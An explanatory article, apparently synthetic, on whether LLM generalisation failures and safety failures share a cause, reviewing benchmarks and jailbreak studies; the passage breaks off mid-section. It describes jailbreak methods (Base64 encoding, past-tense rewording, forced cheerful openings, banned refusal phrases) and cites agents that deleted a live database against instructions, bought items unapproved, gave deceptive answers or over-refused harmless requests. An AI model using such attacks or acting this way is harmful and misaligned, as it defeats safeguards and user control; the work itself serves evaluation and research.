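# Generalisation failures and safety failures in large language models: how they relate, and whether one test suite can measure both

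## What the two kinds of failure are

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat assistants run on such models, and so do agents, which use software tools to do things like book flights, edit files and query databases. Two faults recur in both. Rewording a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and rewording a dangerous request can get a model to grant what it would otherwise refuse. These look like the same fault in two kinds of subject matter, but whether they are depends on what counts as each fault and on what "the same" means.

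### How a model comes to answer and to refuse

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to continue text from a vast and mixed collection, and picks up languages, facts, file formats and many skills that nobody set out to teach. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests and good replies to teach the model to do what a user asks instead of just extending the text. Safety training teaches it to refuse certain requests or answer them with care. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) use the term "restricted behaviours" for what safety training teaches a model to avoid. One of their milder examples is answering a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign. A jailbreak is a prompt rewritten to get the model to answer anyway.

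Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can be capable of handling a kind of input that its safety training does not cover. Wei and colleagues named this mismatched generalisation.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives later. Inputs far from the training data are called out-of-distribution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classifies more than 400 papers on generalisation in natural language processing (NLP). It defines generalisation, roughly, as the successful transfer of knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience, and distinguishes six types. Compositional generalisation means recombining known parts into new wholes, and structural generalisation means handling new grammatical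 forms. Three others are generalisation across tasks, across languages and across domains. Robustness means that the model has learned the task itself and not some accidental regularity in its training data.

For a chat model or an agent, these are the forms of shift that matter most:

- Wording. "Cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan". Robustness is the nearest of the six types.
- Task format. The same question arrives as multiple choice, or with a demand for the answer in a table. This sits somewhere between robustness and generalisation across tasks.
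- Language, which has a type to itself.
- Subject. The nearest type is domain, though that term also takes in style, such as genre and formality.
- Conversation structure. A user spreads over five messages what another user puts into one. None of the six types fits this.
- Length of task. Hupkes and colleagues treat length as a property by which researchers divide their data, for instance by keeping the longer sentences for the test. An agent's task of fifty steps is a more recent version of the problem.

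A little notation shows when a changed reply is a fault. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the right output. The joint distribution of the two factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

and either factor can shift. In covariate shift p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays put: the inputs look different, but each still calls for the same output as before. In label shift the inputs stay the same and the right outputs change. The example in the taxonomy is the phrase "it doesn't run", a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. In full shift both factors change.

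A changed reply points to a fault only when the right reply stays the same. Translating the stop-sign question into Portuguese does not change the right reply, so a model that refused in English should refuse again. But a question about the maximum dose of a drug may deserve a full answer on a service for nurses and a guarded one on a homework site for children, so a model should answer differently in the two settings. Researchers who study either kind of failure therefore use meaning-preserving changes, which alter the wording, format, language or conversation structure but leave the request the same.

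Establishing that a shift has taken place is harder because most developers do not publish their training data. An outsider who calls an input "new to the model" is usually guessing, and Hupkes and colleagues classify such cases as "assumed shift". Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, simple stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of typing errors. The experimenters then put one typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words. The typos are new to this model, and the percentage sets the size of the shift. Outsiders do not have this control when they test a commercial model.

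### Cause and consequence

A generalisation failure occurs when behaviour learned on some inputs does not carry over, as intended, to other inputs that call for the same behaviour. A capability failure occurs when the model cannot understand the input or carry out the task. Both definitions classify a failure by its cause, and one failure can fit both. For example, a model that reasons well in English but barely reads Zulu fails to apply that reasoning to a Zulu question because it cannot understand the question.

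A generalisation failure is a failure to generalise as the developers intended, and it may occur even when the learning method works well, because training data seldom settle what a model ought to learn. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) discusses image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Either the learning method is at fault, or "water means water bird" is the best inference the pictures support. The paper proposes comparing the classifier with an idealised predictor that sets an upper limit on what any practical method could do. If the idealised predictor makes the same mistake, a better algorithm will not help. The paper extends the point to safety using Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. A training record of only safe answers fits the rule "answer safely" and the rule "answer safely unless condition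 E holds" equally well, provided E never came up in training. On this view, most jailbreaks introduce such a condition.

The definition also covers failures in which behaviour does spread to new situations. In goal misgeneralisation, a model keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts.

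A safety failure is an output or action that breaks a stated norm against harm, whatever its cause. The same event can therefore also be a generalisation failure.

The framework for testing agents in Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, has the same division built into its arithmetic. Robustness to wording is the agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Safety is

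1 − P(violation) × E(severity given a violation),

where a violation is a breach of a rule such as "make no unauthorised changes", and severity runs from 0.25 for a minor breach to 1 for a grave one. An agent that breaks a rule in one task out of ten scores 0.975 if every breach is minor and 0.9 if every breach is grave. Changed conditions define robustness and the damage defines safety, so if a rephrased request leads an agent to refund the wrong amount, the same run can lower both numbers.

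The cause of a harm matters again when someone has to prevent it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups harms by the countermeasures they call for. In misuse, the user wants the harm, and in misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. For example, an agent running a power grid causes a blackout by overloading a line that it does not know needs maintenance, which is a safety failure caused by missing knowledge. The paper adds that its groups overlap and do not cover every harm.

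### Which safety failures count

Five kinds of safety failure matter for the comparison. Harmful compliance is carrying out a request that the model should refuse under its safety norms. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Over-refusal fits the definition less well than the others, since refusing a harmless question may hurt nobody. But a model that refused everything would never comply with a harmful request, so the two errors need to be measured together. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran their test platform, *aiXamine*, on more than 120 models. They class both errors as safety failures and describe a model that scored 99.3 for safety alignment while refusing one in three harmless queries.

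Missing warnings are easier to overlook, because the request is innocent. For example, a user asks how to keep a tent warm with a charcoal grill, and the model explains how to light the charcoal but doesn't mention carbon monoxide. Deception covers cases such as one in Shah and colleagues, where a system gives confident answers that pass human checking although it "knows" they are wrong. Shah and colleagues use "knows" loosely, to include biases instilled by training. Unauthorised action occurs when an agent does something its user has forbidden or not approved. Rabanser and colleagues describe a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against explicit instructions, and an OpenAI Operator agent that bought something without the user's confirmation.

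Researchers do not agree on the labels. Deniz and colleagues call a successful jailbreak a security failure and reserve "safety" for intended use, while Shah and colleagues call it misuse. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks and use "safety" only for the severity of operational errors. Two papers that both report "safety scores" may therefore share no test items.

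These definitions classify any observed behaviour by whether it changes when only the form of the request changes and whether it breaks a norm against harm.

| | Breaks a norm against harm | Breaks no such norm |
|---|---|---|
| Changes when only the form changes | The model refuses to explain how to get into a neighbour's email account, then explains it when the user asks for the steps as a table. | The model converts "3 miles" into kilometres correctly and gets "three miles" wrong. |
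| Stays the same when only the form changes | The model recommends an adult dose of a painkiller for a small child, however the parent phrases the question. | The model suggests the same sound substitute for eggs in a cake, however the cook phrases the question. |

A test that looks only for change can miss failures like the one in the painkiller example. Such tests usually measure the flip rate, which is the share of test items whose outcome differs between the original input and a changed version. A model that gives the same dangerous advice every time has a flip rate of zero. Unusual inputs can also be harmless. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) included harmless conversations in Swahili in its tests to catch safety monitors that raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar.

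### Three meanings of "the same phenomenon"

The email example and the miles example are in the same row. People who say the two faults are the same usually mean this, which is the weakest of three possible claims.

The two kinds of failure share a pattern if outcomes change with the form of the input in both. A crossed design tests this by applying the same input changes to ordinary tasks and to safety items. The evidence supports a shared pattern if translation and reformatting flip both answers and refusals, and the changes that do the most damage to one also do the most damage to the other. A change that flips refusals but not answers, or the reverse, is evidence against it. Average accuracy is a poor guide here because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, and rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy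 stays at 60% but the flip rate is 20%.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, compares failures of model testing with failures of safety training because in both, a measurable stand-in can improve while the thing it stands for does not. This similarity does not establish that they have the same cause. The survey does not claim a single cause, and it notes that symptoms such as sensitivity to prompt format are not enough to identify the mechanism.

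An experiment can provide evidence about cause by changing one suspected factor and holding the rest fixed. In 2023 Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by instructing it to begin its reply with cheerful agreement. When they replaced the agreement with "Hello!", the harmful answers stopped. They attribute the effect to a conflict between following instructions and staying safe, which is absent from a miles-to-kilometres question. Cases like this are evidence against a common cause. A common cause would be more plausible if removing one factor, such as a gap in the training data, stopped both the wrong answers and the harmful ones.

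The two kinds of failure have **linked scores** if a model's score on one kind of test predicts its score on the other, or if one remedy improves both. To judge whether two tests measure the same trait, social scientists check whether their scores correlate (convergent validity) and whether they correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different traits (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives an example of convergent validity: if two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

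Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Besides comparing model rankings, they pooled the items of two benchmarks, hid a fifth of the results, and predicted them twice, once assuming that each model has a single underlying ability and once assuming that it has a separate ability for each benchmark. If separate abilities predict better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. If the same method were applied to a robustness benchmark and a safety benchmark, a clear gain from separate abilities would be evidence against a link between robustness and safety, and no gain would be evidence for one.

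Their results also show that such a comparison can easily mislead. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently, and some benchmarks agreed more closely with others of the same format than with others on the same concept. Two multiple-choice tests might therefore correlate only because both are multiple choice.

"Generalisation" is not a single quantity either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained two families of open models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on several unfamiliar datasets. One model scored 86.0% on one of these datasets and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. After they controlled for performance on familiar data, scores on two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The study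 covers one task and no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current systems. It is still a reason to distrust any single correlation between "robustness" and "safety", because a different pair of tests might reverse it.

A more practical test is to fix one failure and see whether the other improves. Suppose developers add paraphrases of ordinary questions to the training data, and rewording a prompt then causes fewer wrong answers and fewer harmful ones. This is evidence of a link, but not necessarily of a common cause. A filter that restated every prompt in plain English before the model saw it might reduce both failures even if they arose separately. If rewording stops affecting whether the model answers correctly but still affects whether it refuses, developers need two fixes, even if the scores were closely correlated across models.

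## How rewording and new formats change answers and refusals

If generalisation failures and safety failures share a pattern, changing the form of a request should affect answers and refusals in similar ways. Researchers have mostly measured these effects in separate studies, with different models, changes of wording and ways of counting failures. Studies of refusal often count a request as a failure if the model complies with any one of several attempts, while studies of ordinary tasks usually report an average. This difference alone can make refusals look more fragile than answers.

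### Answers to ordinary questions

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews early measurements on ordinary tasks, which found that changing a prompt's wording or format had very large effects. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Cao and colleagues (2024) found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Meta's open model Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.4% on the worst. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models paraphrased instructions for 39 tasks, and the paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

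Part of this effect came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but kept the task the same. They scored the results with the conventional multiple-choice method, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options. They also had a second language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of rigid scoring rules, which miss correct answers in an unexpected form.

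The paper's own human check supports this conclusion for averages but not for individual questions. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. The verdict changed under at least one template for 27% of the questions, though most of these changes cancel out in the average. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the verdict changed for almost half.

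Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured the same thing on a larger scale and with newer models, including GPT-5.4-Mini. They generated rewordings of each question automatically and kept only those that other language models judged equivalent to the original. Human annotators agreed with these judgements on 97 to 98% of the pairs they saw. More than twenty models then answered questions from six benchmarks, each question in at least five wordings. The researchers define a question's accessibility as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly, so a value other than 0 or 1 means that the result depends on the wording.

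On two mathematics benchmarks and a test of calling software tools, the median model got 20 to 24% of questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. The share was 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, and 55% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, mainly because the models got most of them wrong in every wording. Most of the models were modest-sized open models or smaller commercial ones, so the shares may differ in the strongest current systems.

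Rewording only the answer options can change a model's score. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), the experimenters replaced the correct option with whichever paraphrase the model scored highest and left the wrong options alone. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, rose by about 8% for a model with one billion parameters and by about 14% for models with three and eight billion. Paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 to 13%. The rise is a best case because of how the paraphrase was chosen, but the models' knowledge of science was the same throughout. The paper reports that frontier models are sensitive to phrasing too.

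Some robustness tests go beyond rewording. In *SAGE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a generator that turns one multiple-choice question into seven variants. One variant restates the question. Another adds a negation, so "what will she do next?" becomes "what will she not do next?" and the correct option changes. Llama-3.1-70B scored 71.5% on the original questions and averaged 35.7% across the variants, while GPT-4o fell from 74.2% to 65.7%. Negation contributed the most to these losses and restatement the least, so the averages are a poor measure of sensitivity to wording. Flawed variants probably caused some of the errors, since only 86.6% of a sample of 350 passed a manual check.

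Templated mathematics problems, in which a program varies the names and numbers in a school word problem, need the same care. Changing Sophie to Omar doesn't change the answer, but changing the numbers requires a new calculation, so a wrong answer may be an arithmetic error.

### Refusals of harmful requests

An early benchmark for the safety side was SG-Bench. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, collected 1,442 harmful requests and put each to 13 models in four forms. In the first, the model simply received the request. In the second, the request came wrapped in one of six jailbreaks, such as an instruction never to refuse or a role for the model to play. The third form was multiple choice: the model saw a harmful answer and a refusal, and had to pick the better one. The fourth showed the model a request with a reply and asked whether the reply was safe. The failure rates, in per cent,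 varied widely between forms, as these four models illustrate:

| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak | Multiple choice | Safety judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.00 | 0.02 | 4.30 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | 13.56 | 6.45 | 15.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.70 | 47.07 | 15.39 | 40.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.08 | 7.37 | 66.08 | 42.96 |

Mou and colleagues take these gaps as evidence that safety training generalises poorly, but the failure rates are not directly comparable. A model that refuses everything never fails on plain requests, whereas a model that guesses fails about half the time on multiple choice and on safety judgements. Refusing to choose an option also counts as a failure, so extra caution made Llama 2 13B look less safe. It failed 31.6% of the multiple-choice items, refusing to choose on 13.9% of all items and choosing wrongly on the other 17.7%.

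The benchmark also varies the text around the task. Telling the models that they were responsible AI assistants reduced jailbreak failures, from 47% to 26% for Mistral 7B. Adding three examples of ordinary questions and answers to that prompt raised failures again in all ten open models, and Mistral's rate rose to 43%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the failure rate on multiple-choice questions in 11 of the 13 models. Claude 3 Haiku's rate rose from 4.3% to 13.9%.

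As with ordinary tasks, the scoring method had a large effect. The failure rate for one set of ChatGPT's replies to jailbreak prompts was 14.9% with LlamaGuard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, as the judge, and 38.7% with ChatGPT as the judge. Mou and colleagues tried four judges, and all four ranked the six models in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates.

SG-Bench changes whole tasks and adds text designed to defeat refusals. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tried smaller changes. He started with requests for harmful material, such as ransomware notes and keylogger code (which secretly records what someone types), and confirmed that the model refused each one. He then wrote 25 variants of every request, which gave the model a role, made the request hypothetical, changed the level of detail, added limits or asked for something more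 abstract. He tested GPT-4o on variants of 65 base requests and GPT-4.1 on variants of 66, then sorted the replies by hand into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance.

GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the reworded variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But 27.7% of the base requests had at least one variant that GPT-4o did not fully refuse, and for GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.8%. The content of the request affected refusals more than the style of the rewording did. Variants asking for ransomware text succeeded in 16% of cases with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1, while neither model ever complied with a request for malware code.

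Several of the variants change the request's meaning. Asking for a high-level, non-operational description of ransomware is a milder request than the original, and a model that answers it may be behaving correctly, but Heverin's scheme can count the answer as partial compliance. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. It rewords each request by machine-translating it into another language and back, gives every model the same reworded text, and separately checks whether the rewording keeps the original intent.

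### Average failure and worst-of-k failure

Heverin's two results come from the same replies. About 5% of the variants failed, and about 30% of the base requests had at least one variant that failed. Besides the flip rate, two statistics are commonly used for results of this kind, and they measure different things.

- Average failure is the share of all attempts that fail.
- Worst-of-k failure is the share of items for which at least one of k attempts fails.

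Let *f* be the probability that a model fails on a randomly chosen variant of a given request. Average failure is the mean of *f* over all requests. If the attempts on one request are independent, worst-of-k failure is the mean of

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Suppose *f* is 5% for every request and a tester tries ten variants. The chance that all ten are safe is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one failure (worst-of-k failure) is about 40%, while average failure is still 5%. With 25 variants, worst-of-k failure would be 72% for the same model.

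The result depends heavily on how evenly failures are spread across requests. If 5% of requests always fail and the rest never do, the average and worst-of-ten failure rates are both 5%. Heverin's data fall between this case and an even spread. If every request had shared the average failure rate, 67% of the base requests for GPT-4o and 74% of those for GPT-4.1 would have had at least one failure in 25 variants. The actual figures were less than half as high. In GPT-4o, all 71 failures came from 18 of the 65 base requests, about four failures each. For those 18, trying a handful of rewordings would usually produce a failure.

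Safety researchers have good reason to report the worst case, because someone who wants instructions for an attack can try again after each refusal and needs to succeed only once. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), for example, reports the share of initially refused prompts for which at least one of ten outputs is a coherent non-refusal. The average suits a mathematics benchmark better because it estimates how often users get a right answer when they ask a question once, in their own words, as most do.

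However, the same arithmetic applies to both answers and refusals. A model that answers each wording of a mathematics question correctly with 95% probability will get at least one of ten wordings wrong 40% of the time, if its errors are independent. A model reported to solve 95% of problems could therefore be just as sensitive to wording as one whose refusals users can break 40% of the time, because the first figure is for a single wording and the second is for any of ten.

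Faghih and colleagues report both kinds of statistic for ordinary tasks. Their Access@5 is the chance that at least one of five wordings gets a correct answer, and their Reliable@5 is the chance that all five do. Subtracting Reliable@5 from 1 gives worst-of-five failure. The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison between models. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy across wordings on MMLU, but Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the model that was better on one measure was worse on the other in 53% of cases. A study that compares average accuracy on ordinary tasks with worst-of-k failure on harmful requests can therefore reach a conclusion that only reflects the difference between the two statistics.

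### Re-running the same prompt

A model can also give different replies to identical prompts. Most systems choose each fragment of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, the system always takes the most probable fragment, which is called greedy decoding. This should produce the same text every time, but often it doesn't. Graphics processors handle many prompts in one batch, and the other prompts in the batch can affect how numbers are rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change one fragment and then everything after it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12 to 58% of greedy responses were identical from one run to the next, and 1.0 to 4.3% of the verdicts on whether the model had refused changed.

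Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request five times with identical wording at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 0, the label changed at least once in five runs for 5 to 12% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed for 13 to 24%. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0 occurred because the judge gave different labels to identical text.

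The number of labels also affects how many requests change label. Under the three-way scheme, 24.9% of requests changed label across all 20 runs. The share falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

Larsen's re-runs show that some of Heverin's escapes might have happened without any rewording. Heverin ran each variant once and did not re-run the base requests, so his data cannot separate the effect of a new wording from the effect of another attempt. He also included only base requests that were initially refused, so only changes towards compliance could show up. A request that a model refuses 19 times out of 20, whatever the wording, would usually have entered the study and would then have had a 72% chance of producing at least one apparent escape. Larsen's models are smaller than Heverin's and the requests differ, so subtracting one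 rate from the other would be meaningless.

Even a model that rarely gives harmful answers will probably give some if asked enough times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered each of 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times. Manual inspection found that about 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. If every request had the same independent chance of failure, a rate of about half a percent per answer would produce that result. Automatic scorers put the share at 50%, 80% or 100%. The highest figure came from a scorer that counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as harmful.

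The remedy is to compare how often answers disagree between two wordings with how often they disagree between two runs of one wording. Faghih and colleagues did this for ordinary questions, using four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, answers differed in correctness more often between wordings than between runs of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. More than a third of the disagreement between wordings would therefore have occurred without any rewording, but a real effect remains. Reliable@5 was also up to 11.3 points lower when the five attempts used different wordings than when they all used the same one.

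For refusals, the nearest equivalent comes from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). The experimenters sampled 100 outputs for each of 100 harmful queries, both in the original wording and in the most harmful of several paraphrases. The share of queries with at least one harmful output rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain gaps of this size on its own, because the original wording also had 100 chances to produce a harmful output. But the gaps overstate the effect of a typical rewording, because they are based on the most harmful paraphrase of each query.

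Counting how many replies change in each direction gives a fairer picture than an average or a worst case. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of what happens to refusals when engineers switch off parts of a model to save computing power, calls a change from a safe to a harmful reply a forward flip and the opposite a reverse flip. If switching off parts had no systematic effect, the two should be about equally common. McNemar's test, a statistical test for paired results, measures how far the counts depart from an even split. Thirty forward flips and ten reverse flips, for example, would rarely arise by chance. In four baseline re-runs of the unmodified models, the net change never exceeded 2.75 percentage points. A study of rewording could use the same method for both answers and refusals.

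### How far the patterns match

The studies that report how many items had mixed outcomes allow a rough comparison, as long as the number of versions stays in view:

| Study | What varied | Versions of each item | Items with mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Wording of mathematics and tool-calling tasks | 7–10 (median) | 20–24% |
| Hua and colleagues | Template, six ordinary benchmarks | 12 | 27% |
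| Heverin | Wording and level of detail, harmful requests | 25, after an initial refusal | 28–32% |
| Larsen | Nothing, harmful requests at temperature 0 | 5 | 5–12% |
| Larsen | Nothing, harmful requests at temperature 1 | 5 | 13–24% |

By this count, refusals do not look more fragile than answers. Heverin's shares are slightly higher than those for ordinary tasks, but the models he tested had two or three times as many chances to change their response, and some of his variants asked for less than the original. Much of the apparent contrast between accuracy moving by a few points and a third of refusals breaking comes from the choice of statistic.

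Both literatures also find that many items keep the same outcome in every wording, with the changes concentrated in the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 89% of requests for copyrighted text had unstable labels, compared with none of the requests about self-harm. He suggests that models' responses vary where the boundary of harm is unclear. On ordinary tasks, the questions whose outcomes change are by definition those that a model gets neither reliably right nor reliably wrong. This resemblance is weak evidence of a link, however, because any yes-or-no outcome will vary most in borderline cases, whatever makes them borderline.

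For the pattern to be shared, the changes that do the most damage to answers must also do the most damage to refusals, and there is little evidence that they do. Results on step-by-step reasoning offer a hint of agreement. It raised most failure rates on SG-Bench's multiple-choice items, and when Faghih and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning, the share of MMLU questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. But the two studies used different models and forms of reasoning, and SG-Bench measured how often models failed, while the Qwen3 result measures consistency across wordings. None of these studies used a crossed design and compared the flips with re-runs. They support the claim that the form of a request affects both answers and refusals, but they don't show whether the same changes do the most damage to each.

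## Safety training that covers fewer inputs than the model understands

The best-known explanation for why models stop refusing a harmful request when its form changes also implies that the same change will often leave their answers to ordinary requests intact. Wei and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to explain why jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, although OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models against known attacks.

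### Two causes of jailbreaks

Mismatched generalisation, introduced earlier, explains this. Pretraining covers more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model understands some inputs that its safety training doesn't cover. When a harmful request takes one of these forms, the model carries it out like any other request.

Let U be the inputs that the model understands and S the inputs on which its safety training works. Failures from mismatched generalisation lie in U \ S, the part of U outside S. The model cannot carry out requests outside U, though a test may score its garbled replies as safe.

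The main example is Base64, an encoding that computers use to transmit data as plain characters. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read requests in Base64, and they answered some that they refused in English. Wei and colleagues thought the models had probably learned the encoding in pretraining, and that their safety training had probably not included such unnatural inputs. This is an inference, because they had no access to the training data. Their other examples include translation into other languages, unusual output formats and long runs of unrelated requests.

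Mismatched generalisation occurs only when a model's capabilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. A model that could not read Base64, for example, could not answer a harmful request written in it. If a crossed design applies such a change of form to both harmful and ordinary requests, the change should therefore turn refusals into answers but leave most ordinary answers the same, which would be evidence against a shared pattern of failure. The missing refusal is still a generalisation failure, but of a different kind from getting a reworded arithmetic problem wrong.

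Competing objectives, the other cause that Wei and colleagues identified, does not require unfamiliar input. Training teaches a model to follow instructions, continue text plausibly and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can bring these into conflict, so that the model can refuse only by breaking an instruction. The demand for a cheerful opening, described earlier, works this way. In another attack, they gave GPT-4 rules that excluded the usual phrases of a refusal, and it answered requests for advice about crime. When they inverted the rules, it answered none of the harmful requests. The inverted prompt was about as long and as odd as the original, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the difference.

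Competing objectives is not a generalisation failure in the sense used here, because the request is in plain English, safety training has covered requests like it, and the model has learned both of the conflicting behaviours. The distinction is not sharp, since one could argue that the model failed to learn which behaviour takes priority in that situation. Attacks can also exploit both causes at once. Wei and colleagues' attacks based on these two principles succeeded on more than 96% of their harmful prompts, but one can't tell from a success rate alone which cause was responsible.

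They also argued that larger models would not solve either problem. Competing objectives arise from what training rewards, which scale does not change. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input and U grows unless developers extend S to match.

The account makes predictions that others have since tested. Refusals should return if the missing kind of input is added to the safety data, or if a request is converted back into a form that safety training covers. A model should also be safest in the language that dominates its safety training, presumably English for most of these models.

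### Past-tense rewording

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested a much simpler disguise than an encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each of 100 harmful requests as a question about the past, up to 20 times, and the attack on a request counted as successful if any of the replies was harmful. Compared with direct requests, the success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a stricter judge, the rate for GPT-4o was 65%.

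These figures count a request as a success if any of 20 attempts worked, but repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. A single past-tense attempt succeeded against GPT-4o for 57% of the requests.

A harder objection is that the rewording changes what the user asks. A historian might want to know how people once committed a certain fraud, and a general answer could be appropriate. But where the harmful content is general knowledge, such as a recipe, the same details answer both the original request and the reworded one. The attack usually worked on requests for general knowledge and sometimes failed on highly specific ones, such as a request for a poem glorifying a particular event.

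Rewording requests in the future tense was less effective than rewording them in the past tense, succeeding for 61% of requests with GPT-4o and 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two hypotheses. The safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about the past as more innocent. Only the first would be a gap in coverage, since the second would mean that the model applies a rule about historical questions too broadly.

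To see whether more coverage would help, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests, mixed with ordinary conversations in different proportions. They used 50 of the harmful behaviours for training and the other 50 for testing. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Refusals in the added training data | Harmful requests granted in the past tense | Harmless requests refused |
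|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The row for 2% is the best evidence for the coverage account. Harmful compliance fell by 50 points on behaviours that were absent from the added data, while over-refusal rose by only three. In the later rows, the model may just have become more likely to refuse any request. The over-refusal test doesn't separately measure refusals of harmless questions about history, which are the ones this remedy is most likely to make the model refuse.

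Later results suggest that the weakness persisted in some models and disappeared in others. In an exchange between the two companies, OpenAI (2025) ran its own safety tests on Anthropic's models and published the results. Claude models were particularly vulnerable to past-tense rewording in these tests, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave detailed historical information on a subject where Claude consistently refused a direct request. Some answers of this kind may be legitimate history.

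*Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) tested a related disguise, which presents the request as a question about something that has already happened. It worked on 52–58% of prompts for models in the GPT-4o family and on none of 50 prompts for two models in the GPT-5 family. The newer models' refusals cited the framing as the problem, while GPT-4o's mentioned only the harmful content. The paper infers that OpenAI had added this kind of framing to its safety training. If so, the added training worked as the coverage account predicts, but only for a disguise that OpenAI already knew about.

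### The same request in a different structure

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) designed their tests to change the form of the content but not its meaning. They presented it in one message or several, as text or as pictures of text, and in English or in translation.

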